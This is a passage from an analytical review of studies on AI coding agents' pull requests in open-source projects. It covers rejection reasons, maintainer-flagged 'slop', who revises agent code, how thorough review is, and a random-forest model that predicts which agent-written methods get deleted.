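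The share of real failures could be higher than 35.7%. It would be 68.8% if every unexplained rejection were due to bad code. Some workflow cases may also hide quality problems, since a maintainer who dislikes a pull request may ignore it until it closes for inactivity. The share could also be lower than 35.7%, because a failed check can come from a fault in the project's own test system.

The reasons for rejection also vary by agent. Peralta and colleagues found that the code was clearly at fault in 47.8% of Codex's 113 rejected pull requests but only 24.2% of Devin's 153, even though Devin had the lower merge rate. Inactivity and other workflow reasons accounted for 45.1% of Devin's rejections.

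Bug fixes should be a better test of the code, because a project is less likely to reject one over taste. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects rejected 46.41% of 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They left out Codex, the agent with the highest merge rate, because they couldn't reliably identify its contribution. They then read a random sample of 306 rejected fixes.

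| Type of reason | Rejected fixes | Share | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 76 | 24.8% | Inactivity (53), replaced by another change (18) |
| Implementation | 31 | 10.1% | Incorrect fix (17), wrong approach (8) |
| Agent service | 26 | 8.5% | Agent crashed or did not respond (23), usage limit (3) |
| Technical | 22 | 7.2% | Failed tests or builds (21), broke existing behaviour (1) |
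| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% | |

Problems with the implementation or with tests and builds account for 53 of the 306 fixes, about one in six. This is much lower than Peralta and colleagues' 35.7%, but the two groups sampled differently, and half of the fixes have no known reason for rejection. Agreement on the labels was also weaker, with a kappa of 0.605.

Abujadallah and colleagues also found that rejected fixes with implementation problems changed a median of 103 lines, and that those with technical problems changed more. Merged fixes received a median of two review comments and rejected fixes received about as many, so rejection doesn't necessarily save a project any review work.

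Other researchers found even more silence:

| Sample of rejected pull requests | Number read | No reason found |
|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues, five agents | 353 | 33.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues, fixes by four agents | 306 | 49.3% |
| Miku Watanabe and colleagues, Claude Code | 92 | 64.1% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, five agents | 545 | 69.0% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, people | 109 | 62.4% |

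The shares vary partly because the researchers looked for different evidence. Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests that had no human comments, and they accepted a failed check as a reason for rejection even if nobody mentioned it. Nakashima and colleagues relied on the written discussion.

The last row is the most useful for interpreting the others because it shows that people's pull requests also close without explanation most of the time. The sample includes only 109 of them, so the difference of about seven points from the agents could easily be chance. An unexplained rejection is normal in open source and doesn't by itself mean that a maintainer distrusted the agent.

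Nakashima and colleagues stress that seven reasons appeared only among agent pull requests, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code. But excessive size accounted for 1.5% of agent rejections and distrust for 0.2%. If excessive size also accounted for 1.5% of human rejections, a sample of 109 human rejections would contain no such case about one time in five. Some of the more common reasons are unrelated to quality. In 2.9% of agent rejections, someone had opened the pull request only to try out an agent or another tool and never meant to merge it.

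### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Some maintainers reject pull requests explicitly because they think an AI system wrote them badly. Such work is often called AI slop, meaning low-value content that people generate quickly and in bulk. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had flagged with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, or with similarly worded labels. They read the 1,959 matches and removed 173 false positives, which left 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

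The oldest pull request with "slop" in a label dates from July 2024. There were few until autumn 2025, when the monthly number rose from 13 in September to 50 in October. It then fell before climbing from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and it stayed near that level in June (327) and July (335), when the data end. Part of the increase may have come from more maintainers learning the word "slop".

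Of the 1,786 pull requests, 11 had merged (0.6%), 1,748 had closed without merging, and 27 were still open. Half of the 1,748 closed within about six and a half hours. Maintainers had already picked out all of these pull requests as worthless, so the 0.6% is not a merge rate for agents in general. The pull requests were usually small, with a median of 37 changed lines, compared with 90 for the agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset.

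Raskin and colleagues recorded every reason that maintainers or bots gave in the pull request's comments. One pull request could have several. The most common reasons from maintainers were:

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's policy on AI | 141 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Pointless change | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
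| Contributor's profile, such as a new account with many submissions | 82 |
| Duplicate | 76 |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 67 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 |
| Build failure | 42 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests were closed or labelled without a reason, but they count 439 such cases, about a quarter of the 1,779 pull requests they could still read. Two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the command-line toolkit Click, supplied 339 of the 439. They also supplied 42% of the whole sample, so the overall pattern depends a lot on the habits of two groups of maintainers. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five flagged pull requests.

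Several of the common reasons for rejection concern where the code came from or who sent it. A project that bans AI-generated contributions will reject even a correct fix. The flags also depend on the maintainers' judgement, since only 13.9% of the contributors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI. Some of the others may have been inexperienced people who wrote poor code themselves. The search probably missed many AI-generated pull requests, since many maintainers close them without using any of the search terms.

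*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in 294 widely used projects, the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while merge rates fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% lower than a statistical model projected from the earlier trend. The data include pull requests made without AI, and other changes in 2025 could have contributed to the fall. But if maintainers have become less willing to accept work from strangers, merge rates from early 2025 may overstate how often similar agent pull requests are merged today.

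Miguel de Icaza's experience has been more positive. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old terminal emulator library, now involve AI. The early AI-written fixes he found in other people's copies of the project treated symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, he writes, such fixes have improved to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". He is grateful that users who would once have filed a bug report now send a patch.

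The patches often still need work. De Icaza runs AI review tools on them before reading them closely, and if the contributor of an important fix disappears, he cleans up the code and merges it himself. A maintainer with less time might close the same pull request. De Icaza gives no merge rate, and some of the early fixes he dismissed were experiments that nobody had submitted, so we can't tell from his account how much acceptance has changed. But the account is from November 2026, more than a year after AIDev's collection ended, and it describes a project where better AI contributions have made maintenance easier.

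De Icaza has also had a contribution rejected. He sent the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already tested in production, and disclosed that he had used AI. The project's maintainers rejected it under their AI policy. The fix was a trial run for some 60 to 80 improvements that his team keeps in its own copy of the engine.

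## Who changes agent code during review, and for what reasons?

Most merged agent pull requests have no visible request for changes. When the code does change, both people and agents revise it, most often to fix bugs. Much less evidence exists on why people delete methods. Kan Watanabe and colleagues counted 323 deletions but did not record the reasons, so the best evidence comes from studies of revisions, review comments and reverted commits.

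### How often a pull request changes

Miku Watanabe and colleagues sampled Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 and found that 214 of the 475 that merged (45.1%) were revised, compared with 214 of 516 merged human pull requests by the same developers (41.5%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is small enough that the true revision rate for the agent pull requests could be anywhere from about 3 points lower than the human rate to 10 points higher.

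The amount of revision was also similar for agent and human pull requests. Both groups had a median of two commits after the first, and the researchers found no significant difference in the number of commits, files or lines. In the median revised agent pull request, the revisions changed 94.3% as many lines as the original submission had, compared with 121.1% in the median human one. A method that survives such a revision may look quite different by the time it is merged.

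The commit counts in AIDev, which Codex dominates, suggested that people revise their own pull requests more often than agent-written ones. Claude Code pull requests show no sign of this pattern.

The 45.1% is nearly twice the rate in the deletion study by Kan Watanabe and colleagues, where 397 of 1,664 merged pull requests (23.9%) changed after opening. Part of the gap arises because Miku Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as revised if it had more than one commit. If an agent made three commits before opening the pull request, the last two would count as revisions under their rule, but Kan Watanabe and colleagues would treat all three as part of the opening snapshot. The mix of agents also differs, which probably matters a lot because Codex pull requests rarely show any sign of review changes.

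Miku Watanabe and colleagues then read every commit after the first in the 214 revised agent pull requests and sorted the changes by type:

| Type of revision | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 102 | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 62 | 29.0% |
| Refactoring | 58 | 27.1% |
| Code style | 50 | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 45 | 21.0% |
| Tests | 35 | 16.4% |
| New features | 33 | 15.4% |
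| Build settings | 30 | 14.0% |
| Automated checks and release pipeline | 15 | 7.0% |
| Performance | 3 | 1.4% |

The shares add up to about 200% because a typical revised pull request had changes of two types. They are also approximate, because the two people who labelled the changes initially agreed on only 64.1% of the labels and settled the rest by discussion.

Many of the bug fixes corrected overly lenient error handling in the agent's code. In one pull request, the code only issued a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the program stop instead. Such a fix changes part of a method without deleting the method.

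The table has no category for removal, so a deleted method could be in almost any row. The few removals among the examples are mostly small. One revision removed the agent's unused imports and variables. Another removed an outdated section of the installation instructions, which is text rather than code. The example closest to a deleted method is a refactoring in which a reviewer found the same start-up logic in several parts of a program and moved it into one shared module. If the agent had written a separate method for each part, this change would have deleted most of those methods.

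### Who makes the changes

A revision can come from the agent, the developer who submitted its work, or a reviewer. To study the reviewers' role, Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests in addition to the rejected ones. They checked whether the agent had revised its code after feedback and whether a reviewer had added commits.

| Agent | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits | Neither | Unclear | Total |
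|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 | 167 |
| Devin | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 | 107 |
| GitHub Copilot | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 49 |
| Cursor | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 33 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 28 (7.7%) | 28 (7.7%) | 288 (79.1%) | 20 (5.5%) | 364 |

Reviewers visibly shaped the code in 56 of the pull requests (15.4%). They mostly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks and project conventions rather than the core of the change. In one Copilot pull request, a reviewer added the corrections and merged the result without asking the agent for more work.

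The 79.1% may include code that no reviewer examined, so it doesn't measure the share that reviewers approved unchanged. Peralta and colleagues describe their sample as pull requests with human comments, but they write that a third of the rejected ones had neither comments nor failed checks. Their filter probably removed only pull requests where every comment came from a bot, and kept those with no comments.

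Reviewers influenced 59.2% of Copilot's merged pull requests and 0.6% of Codex's. Peralta and colleagues suggest that projects using Copilot and Devin have stricter automated checks and expect more rounds of review. That is plausible, but differences in how developers use each agent probably explain much of the gap.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reported that Codex users can review the code before the pull request opens, while Copilot users see it only afterwards. A Codex user who dislikes a method can therefore have it removed before the opening snapshot, whereas a Copilot user would raise the same objection in a review comment.

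Whether a deletion counts as a reviewer's change also depends on which account opened the pull request. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex and Claude Code pull requests, and most of Cursor's, appear under the developer's account, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. Suppose the maintainer of the tide gauge library notices a redundant method just after the pull request opens and pushes a commit that deletes it. That commit counts as a reviewer's change if Copilot opened the pull request, but as the author's own change if the maintainer opened it with Codex.

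The counts fit this explanation closely. Copilot and Devin account for 54 of the 56 cases of reviewer involvement, while the three agents that mostly work through developers' accounts had 2 cases in 208 merged pull requests. The explanation also shows how Miku Watanabe and colleagues could find revisions in nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests when Peralta and colleagues found no reviewer involvement, although the latter had a tiny sample of eight pull requests.

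So the difference between Copilot and Codex is weak evidence about the quality of their code. But if Codex pull requests in Python are also rarely revised after opening, most of the deletion study's 323 deletions probably came from other agents, even though Codex was the most common agent in the data.

Of the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests, 88 (41.1%) had at least one revision commit that named Claude as co-author. Those commits made up 298 of the 873 revision commits (34.1%). The other 575 did not name Claude, which suggests that people wrote most of the revisions. However, developers can also use an agent without keeping the co-author line.

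In 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, a single developer typically did both the reviewing and the fixing, according to an analysis by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou described in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). When only one developer is involved, there is no second reviewer to ask whether a method is needed.

Agents also make many of the fixes after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that, of 263 confirmed follow-up fixes to merged agent code, the agent that wrote the code made 69.6% and people made 27.4%.

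### The missing reasons for the 323 deletions

*What to Cut?* by Kan Watanabe and colleagues does not classify deletions by reason, although its abstract refers to functions deleted for different reasons. It separates whole-file deletions from individual ones, which shows how the code was removed but not why. Comparing snapshots also can't show who deleted a method.

The nearest thing to a list of reasons comes from research on reverting commits, which undo an earlier change. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests. They read 500 of these commits and grouped the causes into eight categories. The four largest were:

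| Cause of the revert | Share |
|---|---|
| Unintended side effects and overengineering | 22.33% |
| Code that did not work correctly | 22.13% |
| Poor code quality | 17.71% |
| Problems with dependencies (outside packages that the code needs) | 12.47% |

It is unclear when these reverts happened. Oukay and colleagues describe the reverted code as unsuitable "after integration", which suggests after the merge, but they counted commits in agent pull requests, which are normally made before the merge. A reverting commit could therefore undo the agent's earlier work in the same pull request, or somebody could have asked an agent to open the pull request to back out code that had already merged. Only the first kind of revert is close to what the deletion study measured, and even then the undone commit may have been made before the pull request was opened or may have added no methods.

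The 2.66% is a share of pull requests, including rejected ones, so it is only coincidentally close to the 2.6% of methods in merged Python pull requests that disappeared before merge.

The rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. Oukay and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how reliable the agents' code is. Reliability may explain some of the difference, but a pull request with a single commit can't contain a commit that undoes an earlier one, and Codex users can discard bad code before opening a pull request. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones (1.1% versus 1.6%).

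### Why somebody might delete a method

**An existing method already does the same thing.** An agent that hasn't read the whole project can easily write a second version of code that already exists. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (October 2026) provides the best evidence on how often reviewers notice this. It covers 92,042 comments that people made on specific lines of agent pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026, so its data is much more recent than AIDev's. A program checked whether the names in each comment matched anything that already existed in the project outside the files the pull request changed.

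Of these comments, 6.5% named such an item. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", which pointed the agent to a helper in a file it had not touched. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of the comments matched, so chance explains little of the 6.5%.

To measure the program's errors, three language models judged a sample of 600 comments on agent and human pull requests, and people checked some of the models' labels. By those labels, 81.6% of the references the program reported on agent pull requests were real, and it found 59.3% of the real ones. Correcting for both kinds of error would put the true share at about 9% of comments. Roughly two thirds of the confirmed references told the contributor to do something with the item, such as reuse it, update it or follow its example. Such references would therefore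 appear in perhaps 6% of comments, and only some of those are about a method that duplicates another. These figures are rough because the correction depends on a small number of missed references.

Reviewers' comments named existing code more often in larger projects, with odds 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The odds rose about as steeply for human pull requests in the same projects, so this isn't good evidence that agents have a special problem with large codebases. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites research on one Python project, crewAI, where agents often didn't reuse existing code when they could have.

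Even a clear request to reuse a helper doesn't always lead to a deletion, because the agent might replace two lines inside a method and keep the method. By the end, the pull requests had changed 10.9% of the files that reviewers named, but nobody checked how many duplicated methods were removed.

**The method goes beyond the task.** The word "overengineering" in the revert study suggests this, but Oukay and colleagues combine it with unintended side effects, so the share for unrequested code alone is unknown. Agents tend to combine several kinds of work. Miku Watanabe and colleagues found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests they sampled, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. However, the most common combination was a new feature with tests, which most maintainers would consider part of the task.

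A reviewer may accept what the code does but want it arranged differently. Refactoring appeared in 27.1% of the revised Claude Code pull requests, for reasons that included duplicated code and architectural choices that didn't suit the project. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Haider and Zimmermann, who sorted 19,450 line comments on agent pull requests into 12 themes. Refactoring was the second most common theme, after functional correctness, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. A language model assigned the labels, and one person checked them.

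Design changes probably cause a good share of the deletions, because merging two methods into one removes at least one method name. But most of the deleted code may remain in another method, in which case the deletion is weak evidence that the project didn't need the code.

**The requirement changes.** A maintainer can ask for something and then decide against it, even if the code is good. This reason has the least evidence behind it, because it isn't one of Haider and Zimmermann's main themes or a revision category of its own. The closest category is new features, which appeared in 15.4% of the revised Claude Code pull requests. In one of these, the agent had written a basic way to post review comments, and a later commit extended it to multi-line comments. That kind of change adds methods. Changed requirements are easier to see when they end the pull request, as when a maintainer closes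 it because another solution has replaced it.

**A test or another automated check fails.** Functional correctness was the most common theme in the comments Haider and Zimmermann studied, and bug fixes were the most common revision in Miku Watanabe and colleagues' sample. Developers usually repair code that fails a check. Deletion is more likely when a style checker flags an unused method, or when a developer gives up on a test that won't pass. Developers can also change the check itself. In one Claude Code pull request, a style checker was incompatible with a newer version of the programming language, so a developer updated the checker, cut back its rules and let the build continue even if the style check failed.

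These studies can't establish which reason is most common, because reviewers can get most of what they ask for without anyone deleting a method. Comments are also an incomplete record. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research on AIDev that found people intervened in a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones, and that the median pull request in both groups had no line comments. Most interventions in agent pull requests gave guidance, such as explaining the project's conventions.

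The gap would be fairly easy to close by reading the commit that removed each method, its message and any comments just before it. Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits by hand, and the 323 deletions would take less work because many of them happened together. Some deletions would remain unexplained, but even a rough breakdown of the reasons would be better evidence than anything available now.

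### Does survival mean that somebody checked the code?

A method can survive because a reviewer read it and wanted it, or because nobody read it closely enough to object. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the records of all 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review and only 15.9% had any recorded participation by a person.

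They then compared agent and human pull requests in projects that had both. The rows below are shares of all the pull requests in each group:

| Recorded reviewers | 9,616 agent pull requests | 5,574 human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Among reviewed pull requests, agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of those written by agents and 52.9% of those written by humans. People took part in reviewing about 30% of each group. If thin review lets unneeded methods through, it probably does so for human code in these projects too.

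On agent pull requests, 25.9% of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. A review by an agent can also lead to a deletion. For example, one agent could report that a method is redundant and another could remove it, with a person involved only at the merge.

Duma and colleagues warn that a pull request with no recorded review may still have been reviewed. A maintainer who reads every line, finds nothing wrong and merges without commenting leaves much the same record as one who never opened the diff. The early review that Codex users can do doesn't appear in the record either. The figures therefore overstate how much code nobody looked at, by an unknown amount.

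Review comments are also scarce on merged pull requests. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports them on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22.0%). Those had about six comments each.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share that were approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of line comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Splitting each person's reviews into an early and a late half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

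Yu and colleagues think that habituation, where reviewers inspect less after many good experiences, best explains this pattern. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved instead. The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it is a share of reviews rather than of pull requests. A reviewer who comments three times before approving a pull request has an approval rate of 25%, while one who approves it immediately has a rate of 100%. If later pull requests needed fewer rounds of review, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful.

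In the same projects, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers were becoming more lenient towards agents specifically. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) reached a different conclusion. It compared 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents, with 228 developers in projects without agent activity as a control group. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

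The two results also conflict on speed. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though that includes time when nobody was looking at the code. Awan's comparison is more convincing about the cause because it includes projects that had no agents. Reviewers probably became more permissive in this period, but agents may not be the reason.

Some evidence suggests that people review AI-written code more closely. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Their own survey of 239 practitioners suggests that reviewers decide case by case. Respondents were more willing to spend time on a pull request if it had a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions, and they didn't object to AI authorship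 as such. Without these conditions, reviewers may put off or reject the whole pull request instead of trimming it, in which case its unneeded methods aren't counted as deletions.

None of these studies measured how many deletions closer review would have produced. As a rough estimate, if the 9,086 methods in unrevised pull requests had been deleted at the 9.9% rate of the revised ones, there would have been about 900 more deletions, bringing the total to nearly four times the actual number. The real number is probably lower, because the pull requests that people chose to revise presumably had more problems.

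## Can a model predict which methods will be deleted?

A model can roughly rank agent-written methods by their risk of deletion, but it can't yet identify the ones that will be deleted. Kan Watanabe and colleagues trained a model that gave a deleted method a higher score than a surviving one 87% of the time. Because deletions are so rare, however, about 95 of every 100 methods it flagged survived. The published results don't show whether the model identified methods that projects didn't need or just pull requests that people were likely to revise.

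### How deleted methods differ from surviving ones

The researchers measured 23 features of each method as it stood when the pull request opened:

| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 | Lines of code, characters, tokens (the words and symbols of the code), words in the name, words in the built-in description |
| Method type | 8 | Whether it is a test, is meant for internal use only, returns a value, or has a name starting with "get" |
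| Contents | 10 | Parameters, variables, calls to other functions, share of comment lines, depth of nesting, number of separate paths through the code |

The comparison excludes methods that were deleted along with a whole file, because a file may be deleted for reasons that have little to do with any one method in it. That leaves about 196 deleted methods to compare with 12,020 that were kept.

Of the 23 features, 18 differed significantly between the two groups on the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. The biggest differences were in size. Deleted methods had more words in their names, more characters and more lines of code.

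Statistical significance is a low bar here. With 12,020 survivors, even a small difference can pass the test, which also ignores the links between methods in the same pull request. The size of a difference matters more, and the study measured it with Cliff's delta, which compares every deleted method with every surviving one:

**Cliff's delta = (pairs where the deleted method is larger − pairs where it is smaller) / all pairs**

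Suppose three deleted methods have names of 3, 4 and 5 words, and four surviving methods have names of 2, 3, 3 and 4 words. Comparing each deleted method with each survivor gives 12 pairs. The deleted method has the longer name in 8 pairs and the shorter name in 1, and 3 are ties. Cliff's delta is (8 − 1) / 12, or about 0.58. A value of 0 means neither group tends to have longer names, and a value of 1 means every deleted method has a longer name than every survivor.

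Meissel and Yao (2024) give the usual rules of thumb for Cliff's delta in *Using Cliff’s Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*. An effect is small from 0.15, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.47, and anything lower is negligible. *What to Cut?* ranks its features by Cliff's delta but doesn't print the values. Name length ranked first, but the gap between the groups could be large, or it could be small and still larger than the gaps for the other features.

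In their conclusion, Watanabe and colleagues describe the deleted methods as showing redundancy in their names, code and documentation. None of the 23 features measures redundancy, and a long name isn't necessarily redundant. Tests might explain the long names, since developers and agents often describe the whole test case in the name, as in `test_export_fails_without_station_name`. If many of the deleted methods were tests, that alone could raise the average name length.

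### How the researchers trained the model

The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts methods with a series of yes-or-no tests. For example, the first test might be whether a method's name has more than four words, and the next whether the method has more than 600 characters. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of methods, and each test uses a feature picked from a random selection. The trees therefore make different errors, and averaging their predictions cancels out some of those errors.

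Deletions are so rare that a model trained on all the methods could score well by always predicting that a method survives. To prevent this, the researchers undersampled the survivors, training the model on equal numbers of surviving and deleted methods.

The model was tested with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the methods into ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Each round's training set had about 176 of the 196 deleted methods and an equal number of survivors, or only about 350 methods in total. More than 98% of the available survivors went unused in each round.

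Undersampling also inflates the model's scores. Deletions made up half of the methods in the training data, compared with about 1.5% in reality. If the scores were accurate for the balanced data, a score of 90% would correspond to a real chance of deletion of about 12%, because the odds of 9 to 1 have to be multiplied by the real ratio of deletions to survivors, about 1 to 66. A tool that showed reviewers the raw score would alarm them needlessly.

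The features that contributed most to the forest's decisions were also mostly measures of size. On a scale where the importance scores of all 23 features add up to 1, words in the name scored 0.16, characters 0.14, tokens 0.09, and lines of code and calls to other functions 0.07 each. Characters, tokens and lines largely measure the same thing, so their separate ranks don't mean much. None of the method-type features made the top ten. This may be partly because the most common measure of importance in random forests gives higher scores to features with many possible values than to yes-or-no ones.

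### The results for 10,000 methods

Four measures describe how well the model did:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged methods that somebody really deleted.
- **Recall** is the share of deleted methods that the model flagged.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all methods, deleted or surviving, that the model classified correctly.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen deleted method gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

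The first three depend on where the model draws the line between "deleted" and "survives". AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

| Predictor | AUC | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | 73.5% | 82.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.621 | 83.6% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 49.8% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| Always "survives" (calculated) | 0.500 | 98.5% | 0% | none flagged |

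The first three rows come from the study, and each random forest value is the median of the ten tests. The conference page, *What to Cut Predicting Unnecessary Methods in Agentic Code Generation*, gives a slightly higher AUC of 87.8%. The precision of random guessing equals the share of deletions in the data, so we know the tests kept deletions at their natural rate of about 1.5%.

At a deletion rate of 1.5%, 150 of every 10,000 methods are deleted. With 82.5% recall, the random forest correctly flags about 124 of them and misses 26. Calculating the number of false alarms from precision gives a slightly different result than calculating it from accuracy, because the published figures are separate medians.

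| | Deleted | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 124 | 2,410 to 2,620 | 2,530 to 2,750 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 7,230 to 7,440 | 7,250 to 7,470 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The model predicts that about a quarter of all methods will be deleted, and about 95% of those predictions are wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare event like deletion, because predicting that every method survives would be right 98.5% of the time but identify no deletions.

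Precision is low mostly because few methods are deleted. If half of the methods were deleted, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 76%. With the real proportions, there are so many surviving methods that wrongly flagging a quarter of them produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

The 82.5% recall is also less precise than it looks. Each of the ten test parts contained only about 20 deletions, so catching one more or one fewer changes the recall for that part by about five percentage points. A recall of 82.5% is halfway between catching 16 of 20 deletions and catching 17.

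### Does the model predict deletions or revisions?

The make-up of the sample made an AUC of 0.871, normally a good result, easier to reach. Of the 12,020 surviving methods, 9,086 were in unrevised pull requests, so they could not have been deleted, whatever their code looked like.

A hypothetical predictor could use only whether people will later revise a pull request, giving every method in the revised pull requests the same high score and every other method the same low one. The 75.6% of surviving methods that are in unrevised pull requests would then rank below every deleted method. The other 24.4% would tie with the deleted methods, and a tie counts as half. The AUC would be 0.756 + 0.122, or 0.878, which is slightly better than the random forest's. The predictor would flag about 26% of all methods with a precision of 6.3%, which is also close to the random forest's results.

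The random forest didn't have this information, so the similar numbers don't show that it worked this way, but the published score doesn't rule it out. Long methods may be more common in large or difficult pull requests, which people are more likely to revise. A fairer test would use only the 397 revised pull requests, where people individually deleted 6.0% of the methods. If the AUC stayed near 0.87, the model would clearly be distinguishing between methods.

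How the researchers split the data could also have inflated the score. They don't say whether they kept all the methods from one pull request in the same cross-validation fold. Suppose an agent adds 20 similar tests, each with a seven-word name and about 400 characters, and a reviewer deletes them all. If the methods are split at random, about 18 will be in the training data and two in the test data. The trees can then learn to associate seven-word names and about 400 characters with deletion, and classify the other two correctly. That pattern wouldn't help predict deletions in new pull requests, which is the model's purpose.

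Keeping each pull request in one part would prevent this. Keeping each project in one part would be stricter, because a project's reviewers and practices also affect what survives. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that attributes of the submitter mattered more than any other group of features in whether a pull request was merged, for both agents and people. This is another reason to expect methods in the same pull request to be kept or deleted together. The best test would train on older pull requests and predict newer ones, since that is how a project would use the model.

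### Could the ranking help a reviewer?

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that predictions could let reviewers concentrate on essential code. If that means spending less time on methods flagged as likely to be deleted, it is risky. About 95% of the flagged methods end up in the project, so reviewers would give less attention to roughly a quarter of the surviving code. Since the model seems to rely heavily on size, the flagged methods would also tend to be long, and long methods are more likely to need careful reading.

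The ranking makes more sense as a list of methods to question first. A flagged method is about three times as likely to be deleted as the average method, while an unflagged one has about a 1 in 280 chance of deletion. The merged pull requests in the study added 7.4 methods on average, so a typical one would get about two warnings. Only one pull request in ten or eleven would contain a correct warning, so most reviewers would probably start to ignore the tool fairly soon.

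The model would help more with a very large pull request. If an agent submits 200 methods and the reviewer has time to question only 50, starting with the 50 highest scores should find most of the methods that will be deleted. This assumes the model works equally well within a single pull request, which the study didn't test. A project could also ask the agent to explain why each flagged method is needed before a person looks at it, so that false alarms take little of the reviewer's time.

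The study reports results at only one cut-off, and a stricter one would produce fewer false alarms. One can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that the scores of deleted and surviving methods follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.871. This assumption reproduces the published recall at the published rate of false alarms almost exactly. Of 10,000 methods, the 740 with the highest scores would then include about 80 of the 150 deletions, raising precision to 11%. The top 275 would include about 50, raising it to 19%. The real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, and if the reported AUC is inflated, these estimates are too.

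The model can also learn only which methods reviewers deleted, so it repeats their mistakes. If a useless method was merged because nobody read it, it counts as a survivor, and the model learns not to flag similar methods. In a project with careless reviewers, a model that predicted deletions perfectly would flag almost no methods.

### The GPT-4o baseline

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for comparison. They gave it the source code of one method at a time and asked it to predict whether the method would survive code review and briefly explain why. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, so the result is mostly of historical interest. The reported numbers are also inconsistent with each other.

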